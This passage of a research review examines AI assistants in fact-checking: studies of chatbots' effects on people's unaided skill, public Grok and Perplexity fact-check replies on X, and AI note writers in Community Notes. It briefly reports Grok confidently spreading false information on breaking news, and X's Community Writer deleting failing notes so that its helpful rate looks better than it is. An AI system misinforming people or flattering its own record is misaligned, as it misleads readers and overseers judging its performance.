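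A more serious doubt is that some self-searchers may have searched the web again at the follow-up. Churina and colleagues write that everyone judged the new claims without tools, but they did not log what this group consulted. Ten days earlier, the same people had received instructions to open new tabs and search. If some did so again, the group's score partly measures searching rather than unaided ability. One reason to suspect this is that the group did slightly better on unfamiliar claims without help than it had in the first session with the whole web available. A 16-point gain from one short session would also be remarkable. Jaidka and colleagues cite an hour-long, in-person media-literacy course in India that produced no measurable improvement.

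The first session's instructions also allowed any tool, including chatbots, so this was not strictly a group without AI. The result is a good reason to run a randomized comparison between practice with an assistant and practice alone, but it does not yet establish that practice alone works better.

### A questioning chatbot in three countries

A chatbot that asks questions might teach more than one that gives a verdict. Jaidka and colleagues tested this between October 2024 and February 2025 with more than 4,000 people in the United States, India and Singapore. They used real photographs with misleading captions, including the one of the Amish parade from Ohio. They randomly assigned participants to receive unrelated news, links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot that ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The chatbot followed a Socratic script, asking whether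 the picture matched the caption, what the evidence showed and where the claim came from, and then summed up.

Right afterwards, the chatbot group averaged 3.268 on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with 3.206 for the group that read unrelated news. The difference of 0.097 standard deviations is small, but it was the largest immediate gain from any of the three kinds of help and the only statistically significant one. All three kinds of help also made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

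The researchers could match about 2,100 people to their answers a week later. By then, the chatbot group's score had dropped by 0.100 points relative to the control group's (p = .09), while the scores of people given links or a written explanation had changed about as much as the control group's. The chatbot group's drop was larger than its initial gain of 0.062, leaving it about 0.04 points below the control group on a five-point scale. That difference is far too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size, so it isn't good evidence that the chatbot did harm.

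The decline looked clearer in India, where it was 0.163 points (p = .075), or 0.528 points (p < .001) when the researchers measured it from the last false item each person saw in the first session. It was about as large on new claims as on repeated ones. In Singapore the decline appeared only on repeated claims, and in the United States there was essentially none. These differences between countries may be due to chance, since the researchers found no sign in a formal test that the chatbot's effect varied by country (p = .77).

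The Indian result is the only sign in the three studies that an assistant made people worse than a control group at judging claims they had not discussed with it. It comes from one of three countries and one of several measures of the change, so it is weak evidence until it is replicated.

Judging by the logs, one reason the procedure did not transfer may be that people can answer every question in a script without seeing what the questions are for. One American participant learned from the chatbot that the parade photograph came from Ohio, not Pennsylvania, and replied that Ohio has many Amish people, which "makes the March more truthful". The chatbot was also rigid, and some users complained that it was slow or kept repeating itself. Current assistants converse far better, but these studies did not test whether that helps people learn.

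### No benefit, lost skill or forgetting

These results invite the conclusion that assistants make people worse at checking claims. They fit two milder explanations at least as well.

The Althea groups' accuracy on old claims fell by more than 25 points in ten days because participants forgot what they had learned about those claims, as people ordinarily do. This forgetting is weak evidence about their skill at verifying claims, since people also forget what they read in a newspaper.

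An assistant may also bring no lasting benefit, leaving its users only as good at judging new claims as people who never had it. The randomized groups in the Althea experiment showed this pattern, as did the pooled results from the three countries, within the limits of their precision.

Losing skill would mean becoming less accurate than one would have been without the assistant, and staying that way. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the wasting away, through sustained disuse, of a skill that a person once had. The experiments on claims involved only one session with a chatbot, or three in a month, so they were too short to detect deskilling in this sense, whether or not it occurs.

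These experiments could detect a temporary drop in performance just after people use an assistant, and there is good evidence for such a drop from other tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Some solved problems with GPT-5 and others without it. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

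In the first experiment, on fractions, the researchers may have excluded more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group. They corrected this in the second experiment, where people who had used GPT-5 solved 71 percent of the final problems and the control group solved 77 percent. In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 percent and the control group 89 percent. In the first and third experiments, people who had lost the assistant also skipped significantly more problems than the control group.

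These people had probably practised less during the session or were less willing to make an effort, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. The same mechanism could explain why accuracy in the study by Rani and colleagues fell most clearly right after people had used the chatbot and partly recovered by the next session. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

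Evidence of lasting loss comes from longer use in other fields, and it is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of cases before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4 percent afterward. But only nineteen doctors took part, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

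Trattner cites further evidence on both sides. An analysis of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months estimated that those who adopted AI got higher scores on homework but lower scores on exams taken without it. In a decision-making experiment, people showed neither loss of skill nor learning after the researchers removed their assistant. Long reliance can plausibly erode a skill, though how much probably depends on the task. Nobody has yet run a controlled experiment long enough to measure this effect on checking claims.

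### Whether weaker checkers would lose more

If relying on an assistant erodes skill or merely replaces practice, and weaker checkers rely on it most, the gap in unaided ability will widen. The CANDY study gives some reason to think that weaker checkers do rely on it most. Its least educated participants seemed to adopt most of GPT-4o's verdicts, while master's students seemed to catch some of its mistakes.

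The fraction experiments had more mixed results. In the second one, 61 percent of the people with access to GPT-5 said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group later solved 65 percent of the final problems without it, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap. The two groups had scored about equally on an earlier test, so there was no sign that weaker participants were the ones asking for answers, but the test had only three easy problems and could have missed real differences in ability. Liu and colleagues warn that students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable, but they did not measure this.

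Heavy reliance on an assistant can also hide weak unaided ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) varied the cost of asking for AI help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. If weaker checkers ask most often, a test that allows the assistant will overstate their unaided ability most, and the gap between weaker and stronger checkers will look smaller than it is.

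The three studies of claims and news do not report whether less educated or less able people kept less of their gains, or lost more ability, than others. In Churina and colleagues' statistical model of the immediate gains, more educated people improved slightly less. That estimate combines the Althea groups with the news readers, so it does not show who benefited more from Althea. More educated people may also have had less room to improve. Jaidka and colleagues found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking judged claims more accurately, but did not test whether the chatbot's effect varied with reflective thinking.

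A study would need roughly 6,000 people across two groups at the follow-up to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in the assistant's effect between more and less educated people. This estimate is based on the precision of the Althea experiment, where about 150 people per group returned.

The gap in unaided accuracy between stronger and weaker checkers could also widen without anyone losing skill. Suppose that checking claims alone raises a person's later accuracy by five points, while checking with an assistant adds nothing. If 60 percent of stronger checkers but only 20 percent of weaker ones still check claims alone, the stronger group gains three points on average and the weaker group gains one, so the gap grows by two points.

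Many weaker checkers would not practise even without an assistant, though this argument assumes they would. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people with little formal education more often said they did not know where to check a doubtful claim. For someone who would otherwise have scrolled past the claim, the fair comparison is with the people who read unrelated news, and the Althea experiment found no clear loss relative to them. People who used to check claims themselves lose the most practice when they use an assistant, and they are probably the stronger checkers.

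### When help is always available

Some people would reply that these results matter little, because nearly everyone carries a phone and will keep access to the assistant. People stopped doing long division when calculators became cheap, and few regard this as a disaster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that a person working with AI is often more capable than before, even if the same person may be less capable alone. In the Althea experiment, people with the system judged 84 percent of claims correctly, more than the self-searchers did in either session. Even if practice alone produces a real gain, people would still have judged claims like these more accurately by keeping the assistant.

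The simple model shows how far this reply goes. A person who hands a share *c* of claims to an assistant gains c(a − h) overall, where *a* is the assistant's accuracy and *h* the person's own. If relying on it lowers the person's unaided accuracy by *d*, the loss applies to the remaining claims and costs (1 − c)d. The person is worse off overall only if

d > c(a − h) / (1 − c)

In the earlier example, the assistant is right 85 percent of the time. If a weaker checker who is right 60 percent of the time unaided uses it for half of all claims, their unaided accuracy would have to fall by more than 25 points before using the assistant lowered their overall accuracy. For a stronger checker who starts at 75 percent, the threshold is 10 points. If they use the assistant for only a fifth of claims, the thresholds drop to about 6 and 2.5 points.

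The argument that people will always have the assistant is therefore convincing for those who ask it about most of the claims they doubt, and more so for people who are worse at checking claims themselves. It is less convincing for people who rarely ask, although they also have little opportunity to lose their skill.

The calculation also leaves out how assisted accuracy falls when people lose the skill to catch the assistant's errors. Liu and colleagues make a related objection to the comparison with calculators, which is that a student who relies on a calculator for fractions and never understands them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, people who have never compared two sources themselves may not understand why an assistant prefers one of them. Children who grow up with assistants could miss that experience, and experiments on adults who already have some skill can't measure this effect.

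Assistants can also go down, or give many users the same wrong answer at the same time. The 84 percent figure comes from claims that professional fact-checkers had nearly all settled before the experiment began, so Althea could often look up the answer. When nobody has investigated a rumour, more depends on the user's own judgment.

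## Records of public fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X

On X, a user who doubts a post can reply with a question such as "@grok is this true?" Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then answers publicly in the thread. Perplexity, an AI search company, has run a similar account. Unlike answers in a private chat, these public answers can also help readers who would never have checked the post, so they could narrow the verification gap without any effort from weaker checkers. The threads also record what people ask when researchers haven't chosen the claims for them.

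### How many people see the answers

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, sampled 41,735 exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025, when Grok-4 was the current version. Half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer when checked again after 48 hours. The posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304 views. About half of the requests came deep in a thread. The people asking had fewer followers than the original posters and asked a median of 7.8 hours after the original post, when most of its readers had probably moved on.

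The median describes a typical answer but understates the total benefit, because a few answers reach many people and raise the mean to 147 views. Grok posted more than 300,000 replies a day, and about a fifth of the sampled exchanges involved fact-checking. If the fact-checking replies drew average audiences, they received roughly 10 million views a day. Some of those views came from the askers or from people scrolling past. Readers who see a doubtful post in their feed without opening the thread will not see the answer.

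### Who asks, and about whose posts

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) has the largest set of records, with 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. The requests were mostly about politics, economics and current events. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the paper with a count of 1,555,275.

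Fact-checking requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Other researchers put the share for Grok higher, probably because they defined fact-checking differently. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 by main purpose. They classified 17.8 percent as verification, 36.6 percent as general requests for information, 12.5 percent as debate and 9.9 percent as humor. Mei and colleagues allowed an exchange to have several purposes and counted fact-checking in 21.7 percent.

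Some users who make these requests are not trying to find anything out. In 18.9 percent of the exchanges that Mei and colleagues sampled, users wanted support for their own side of an argument, and they often opened with phrases such as "isn't it the case that". Wack and Warren used a language model to classify queries from people who asked Grok if something was true, and it labeled 24.4 percent as rhetorical or not genuine requests for verification.

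It is also hard to tell from the records whether people ask regularly. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8 percent of users called on Grok only once, but they drew a random sample of Grok's replies, so someone who appears once may have asked many times.

Renault and colleagues found that people who requested fact-checks from Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, so Republicans were not using the bots mainly against their opponents. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary raters had done in earlier studies. These results cover only posts that somebody questioned, which may differ from what each party posts overall.

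Assuming both parties check equally often, this split could widen the accuracy gap between them only if one assistant were less accurate than the other.

### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts with human fact-checkers' ratings of 100 posts. They also compared the two bots with each other on all the posts that both had rated.

| Comparison | Agreement |
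|---|---|
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |

Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, but its disagreements were not necessarily errors, because fact-checkers themselves often disagree about whether a post is false or merely uncertain. A bot as good as one more fact-checker would agree with the others about 64 percent of the time, which makes that rate the fair benchmark. Both bots fell significantly short of it. They differed from each other by only about three points on 100 posts, which is too little to show that either party's preferred assistant was more accurate.

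Wack and Warren report that, in the later version of the study, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain and agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. An excellent bot could score somewhat above that rate, but nowhere near 100 percent. If all three rated every post, a bot that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen fact-checker at most about 80 percent of the time. Grok-3, a 2025 model, scored 57.9 percent, close to the fact-checkers' own agreement rate.

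Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its API, which lets software developers send questions directly to a model. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their level of agreement did not differ significantly from that among the fact-checkers themselves. One possible reason is that the bot has to answer at once, sometimes before anyone has reported on the claim, while researchers can query the API later. Whatever the cause, audits that use the API may overstate the quality of the answers people get in threads on X.

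On 13.6 percent of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so in most other disagreements at least one bot gave an intermediate verdict. Wack and Warren found a similar rate in early 2026, when they gave a Perplexity model 400 posts that Grok had called true or false. The model reached the opposite conclusion on 64 of them, or 16 percent. A user who asks both bots will therefore sometimes find that they disagree, but will still have to work out which one is right.

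### Effects on belief when readers know the bot's name

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Fact-checks from the bots made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

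On X, the bot's name always appears above its answer, so the condition that named Grok is closest to real use. People who request a fact-check can choose a bot they trust, but others reading the thread see answers from whichever bot was tagged. Because Grok's askers lean Republican, Democrats reading these threads will often see answers from an assistant that many of them would not have chosen.

People in both parties may have learned something despite the difference between them. Correct verdicts worked across political lines in the experiments by He and colleagues, though the chatbots tested, unlike Grok, had no public reputation. People's opinions of Grok may also depend on what they think of its owner.

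### Fast answers and slow notes

X also has a user-run correction system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts. X displays a note only after raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. Bobek and colleagues matched 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about with the public records of Community Notes. Only 4.9 percent of the posts had received any note, and X displayed fewer than a fifth of the notes contributors wrote. Posts that users had asked Grok to verify were more likely to have a displayed note, but only 2.2 percent did.

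Grok was much faster than Community Notes. Its median response time was under three minutes in spring 2025, and Wack and Warren measured 59 seconds in early 2026, while the first displayed note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. For 85.7 percent of the posts that eventually got a note, someone had already asked Grok.

Grok's reply comes faster than a note, but it reaches fewer people and nobody reviews it before it appears. A displayed note appears directly under the post for every reader, while Grok's reply is in a thread that few people open. Speed is also least useful when a story is new and reliable reports are scarce. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran among the events about which Grok confidently spread false information. In such cases, a public answer misleads onlookers as well as the person who asked.

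Bobek and colleagues found that posts that drew more requests to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a displayed note, after controlling for other characteristics such as the number of replies. They conclude that the two systems mostly work in parallel and complement each other.

Another analysis suggests that Grok may be replacing some of the volunteers' work. According to the newsletter Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch on X. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection. The two findings are compatible because Bobek and colleagues examined only posts with at least one request to Grok, so they could not tell whether the bot's arrival had reduced note-writing across the platform. Zhou and Hou measured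 the overall decline, but other changes on X at the time might also have contributed to it.

### Confirming that a claim is true

A person who doubts a true report needs an answer as much as one who believes a false report. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles that found people were worse at recognising true news than false news. Yet most correction systems are designed mainly to correct false claims.

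To find out how often people question true claims, Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Their final sample covered 29,294 posts. Grok judged 19,042 of these true or false, and 51.4 percent of those verdicts were "true". Across the topics they examined, the share ranged from 49.4 percent for religion and identity to 58.3 percent for science and climate.

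That estimate relies on Grok's own verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. When the Perplexity model reached a clear conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. With the Perplexity model as the standard, the share of true claims, counted by request, would be 50.2 percent. Both models could be wrong about the same posts, so their agreement may overstate Grok's accuracy.

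Wack and Warren also had to leave out the 11.5 percent of posts that had disappeared by August 2026, and people may be more likely to delete false posts than true ones. But even if every missing post had been false, about 45 percent of the questioned posts would still have been true.

Professional fact-checkers rarely rate claims as true. Across 39 organisations, 8 percent of verdicts were "true", or 11 percent including "mostly true". The share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. These organisations choose what to check, and they look for claims that are spreading widely and may do harm. Wisconsin Watch is an exception. It answers readers' questions, and 73.7 percent of its verdicts in the data were "true".

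Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that questioned posts were not misleading, but X's rules keep such notes off the posts regardless of their ratings, so other users can't see them. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6 versus 50.0 percent of ratings). Of the posts that Grok judged true, 89.6 percent had no note.

Readers therefore learn very little from a missing note or fact-check, because the claim may be true or may not have been checked. People who are good at checking claims can often settle the question by looking for better coverage. Those who know only one place to look, more often people with little formal education, may remain unsure. An assistant that is willing to confirm claims could help them most, though a mistaken confirmation could leave them believing a falsehood.

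### Who benefits from public answers

People who ask for a fact-check benefit most directly, because they get an answer to their own question, usually within minutes. They may also face less hostility when they correct others through Grok than when they do it themselves, an association reported by Caramancion (2026) in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*. Grok may not be the cause, since people may use it in different kinds of disputes from the ones they take on themselves.

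However, Grok replied to only 62 percent of the posts that tagged it in the sample by Mei and colleagues. Wack and Warren found that 30.4 percent of its answers named a source or included a link, 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without any evidence. Someone who wants to trace the claim to its source usually has to ask again or search for it themselves.

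People reading a public fact-check depend on how well someone else phrased the question. The Indian news site The Quint describes a thread about a post that used an education survey to compare the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Grok and Perplexity both confirmed the post. Then one user reworded the question to Perplexity and got a different answer, and another user who supplied more context was told that a direct comparison could mislead. Readers who stopped after the first reply saw only the confirmation and missed the later answers that more skilled askers obtained.

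Payment now affects who can ask Grok questions in public. In March 2026, X restricted requests in threads to paying subscribers, though other users could still ask Grok in a separate tab (Pluboard, *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users*, 2026). By October, according to Wack and Warren, the restriction applied only at times of high demand, which are likely to include major news events, when many people want to check the same post. At such times, users who don't pay can still get a private answer, but other readers of the thread won't see it, and subscribers decide which posts get a public answer.

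In both samples that covered all languages, only about half of the requests were in English, and Spanish was the next most common language. Grok replied to English requests only slightly more often than to requests overall. None of these studies shows whether its verdicts are equally accurate across languages. Renault and colleagues collected requests in English, and Wack and Warren searched for English phrases. Earlier audits of other models give reason to expect worse answers in languages with little training data.

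People who don't use X get no direct help from answers posted there, but they may benefit if fact-checkers use the requests to decide what to investigate. Indicator publishes a tracker of the posts that draw the most English-language requests to Grok. Mantzarlis considers a large number of requests a good sign that a post contains either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, regardless of Grok's answer. About half of the posts that users ask about appear to be true, so fact-checkers who follow the tracker would also have reason to publish more articles confirming true claims.

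The records cannot show whether any of this narrows the gap between weaker and stronger checkers, because they contain no information about users' education or income, or about whether anyone opened a source or changed their mind. Mei and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the people who tagged Grok had posted at least 1,000 times, so most askers were experienced users of X. The records count onlookers only as views, which don't distinguish a graduate who had already spotted the error from someone who would otherwise have believed the post.

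The records also omit private use. Each post on X has a button that opens a chat with Grok, which people who are embarrassed to ask in public may prefer. When X limits public requests to subscribers, some non-subscribers will also move to private chats, so the public records will increasingly reflect people who pay.

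## Community Notes and the arrival of AI note writers

A Community Note appears directly under a post, so it can correct readers who would never have checked the post's claims. The system began in 2021 on Twitter, now X, and only people could write notes until September 2025, when X also began accepting them from AI note writers, automated programs that propose notes for people to rate. The first few AI note writers wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that by May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of them.

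### From a flagged post to a displayed note

Any user who suspects that a post is misleading can ask for a note. Volunteers called contributors write the notes, usually with a link to a source. They start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. They can then write about any post, even if no one has asked for a note.

Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. About once an hour, a scoring program uses all the ratings to give each note a status. X shows notes with the status "helpful" to everyone who sees the post, after a hold of 30 to 60 minutes. Notes with the status "not helpful" or "needs more ratings" stay hidden from the public. A note's status can change for two weeks and then locks.

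### The bridging algorithm

A majority vote would let whichever side had more raters decide which notes appear. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out its core as a prediction of how each rater will score each note, where helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0:

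predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The constant μ is a baseline for all ratings, and the rater intercept is how generous the rater is. The rater factor is the rater's position on a scale inferred from past ratings alone. In practice, this scale lines up with politics, with the left at negative values and the right at positive ones. The note factor measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of the scale. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for raters' generosity and political leaning.

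A note currently appears under a post only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes a few further checks. Suppose that μ and the rater intercept add up to 0.3 for every rater, and that 90 percent of raters have a factor of 0.5 and the other 10 percent have a factor of −0.5. The table compares two notes under these assumptions.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
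| Note intercept | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Note factor | 1.0 | 0 |
| Predicted rating, plus side | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Predicted rating, minus side | −0.10 | 0.72 |
| Average over all raters | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

Note A fails both tests and note B passes both. A has the higher average only because most raters share its leaning. If the two sides were equally large, A's average would drop to 0.40 and B's would stay at 0.72. A's predicted rating from the minus side falls below zero because the formula has no lower limit.

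The program looks for the values that best fit the ratings, but with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors, so support that politics could explain mostly ends up in the factor. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like about nine imaginary ratings that found the note no more helpful than expected. If a note has *k* real ratings that average *r* more than the rest of the formula predicts, then

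note intercept = r × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with an *r* of 0.50 needs 36 ratings to reach an intercept of 0.40, and one with an *r* of 0.45 needs 72. Whether a note appears therefore depends on how many ratings it gets as well as on how good it is. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undisplayed notes that failed only the intercept test, and a third of them would have passed with more ratings of the same kind. But among such notes at least six months old, 44 percent received no ratings from established contributors after the first day.

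In November 2025, X added a second scoring model that can display notes with fewer ratings, so some notes now appear without passing the main model's tests.

### Less spread, but few notes and late ones

Displayed notes slow the spread of misleading posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at X, review the evidence in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced spread by an average of 62 percent and doubled the odds that the post's author would delete it. In a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97 percent were entirely correct.

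These reductions apply only after the note appears. Laprevotte cites earlier studies which found that a post had typically received about 80 percent of its engagement by then. If a note cuts the remaining fifth by 46 to 62 percent, total engagement falls by only 9 to 12 percent. This estimate is rough because the studies used different samples and measures, but it fits another study's finding that introducing Community Notes only slightly reduced engagement with misinformation across the platform.

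Notes still appear late, on average 26 hours after the post according to Laprevotte, and X displays only about 9 percent of the notes that contributors propose. According to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*, 88 percent of all notes are waiting for ratings. In July 2026, X was working on alerts for people who had liked, reposted or replied to a post that later received a note (Mehrotra, 2026, *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*). The alerts could reach some early readers, but not those who read the post without interacting with it.

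Some well-supported notes never appear because one side won't accept them. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim began with screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating its totals. The Associated Press and California's governor disputed it, and people and AI writers proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

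Organised groups can also lower a note's rating. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's claims as unhelpful. The note, which had been visible, lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

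Laprevotte proposes displaying a note if the ratings behind it are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes that X displayed in the past. Applied to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X displayed. Laprevotte judged their quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These contributors' ratings were favorable 86 percent of the time for the added notes and 91 percent of the time for the notes X displayed.

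The rule would make it harder to suppress notes but easier to promote them. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could block 24 percent of the notes it targeted under X's current system and 6 percent with the new rule. But five accounts working together could get 18 percent of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4 percent.

### What an AI note writer has to do

Anyone can build an AI note writer if they have an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The AI writer must pass automated checks on its 50 most recent attempts before raters see its notes. For example, at least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must be free of harassment and abuse. Its daily quota then depends on a score, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total. A score of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and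 20 percent allows 500.

AI writers can write notes only on posts from lists that X gives them, while people can choose any post. The lists contain posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or in other ways, such as replying "@grok is this true?" A public question to Grok can therefore lead to a note that every reader sees. Raters can tell that a program wrote the note, and they rate it by the same rules as any other.

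Finding evidence can be harder for a program than for a person. DiResta built an AI note writer for claims about US elections and found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Election officials also answer rumours on Facebook or X, where a person can read the reply but the program often can't. The program then has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes the same information.

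### How raters judge AI notes

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of AI and human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The program declined to write notes for about 36 percent of the posts, mostly because readers were unlikely to find them misleading. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The AI and human notes together received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

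Li and Bakker estimated how much higher the same rater would score an AI note than a human one. For a rater with a factor of *f*, their estimate is

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

A rater exactly in the center (*f* = 0) scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes, which averaged about 79 on a scale of 0 to 100. The advantage shrinks toward both extremes, but faster on the right. It is still 10 points at −0.5 but only about 1 point at 0.5. The formula predicts that raters prefer human notes beyond about 0.55 on the right, but only near −1 on the left.

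Li and Bakker also sorted raters into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups, and all three rated AI notes higher on average. But the estimated advantage among right-leaning raters was only about 1 point, so they found AI and human notes roughly equally acceptable. One possible reason, which Li and Bakker did not test, is distrust of the sources, which He and colleagues also suggested for conservatives in their chatbot experiments. The AI writer cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent of human notes, while people most often cited other posts on X.

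Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes, and less often called them argumentative or biased. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. But they more often thought an AI note was not needed, giving that reason in 37 percent of their less favorable ratings of AI notes, compared with 26 percent for human notes. The program often took jokes, satire and opinions literally. Its advantage over human writers was largest on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

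All of these results concern what raters found helpful. Raters on both sides can find a note helpful even when it is wrong, and nobody in this study independently checked the notes' accuracy.

### Why raw display rates mislead

X displayed 13.1 percent of Li and Bakker's AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human notes on the same posts, which seems to contradict the AI notes' better ratings. The difference probably comes from timing. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, while people could start at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes get fewer ratings, so the median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51.

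Because of the penalty on the note intercept, this delay lowers a note's score. In Laprevotte's formula, a note with an *r* of 0.50 gets an intercept of 0.43 after 51 ratings but only 0.36 after 22. X could therefore display one note and not the other even if raters found them equally helpful.

To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of contributors who had rated every note on a post, and reran X's scoring program on them. The AI notes now scored slightly higher, by an estimated 0.019. X would have displayed 2.4 percent of the AI notes and 1.9 percent of the human ones, a difference that chance could explain. Both shares are low because this method discards most of the ratings.

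AI notes have a small advantage for an individual reader. When contributors rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they scored them the same 71 percent of the time. They preferred the AI note 15.8 percent of the time and the human note 13.2 percent. People who rate every note on a post may be unusual, although Li and Bakker found that they resembled other raters in their politics and in how generously they rated. The note a person read first may also have affected how they judged the other.

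Other data show the opposite raw gap. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. This comparison favors the AI writers because they worked only on posts that users had already questioned, while people wrote about any post. People also used 17.6 percent of their notes to say that a post was not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate to at most 10.8 percent, so they explain only a small part of the difference, and the choice of posts may explain more.

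### X's own AI writer

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86 percent between August 2025 and September 2026, and they attribute the growth to AI writers. That is plausible given how many notes these programs write, but the comparison has no control group. X also added its second scoring model between those two dates, which may account for some of the increase.

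A single program, the Community Writer, wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed notes in June 2026. X itself runs it through several accounts. The program's notes received 55 percent of all views of displayed notes but only 22 percent of contributors' ratings.

The program first predicts which questioned posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data then research these posts and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that seem unhelpful, repeat recent mistakes or cite sources that don't match an image in the post. After publication, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

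Deleting weak notes early saves raters' time and explains part of the Community Writer's efficiency. It also makes the program's share of helpful notes look higher than it is if the deleted notes aren't counted. When DiResta included the deleted notes, about 9 percent of the notes from X's accounts were rated helpful, a rate similar to that of other successful AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

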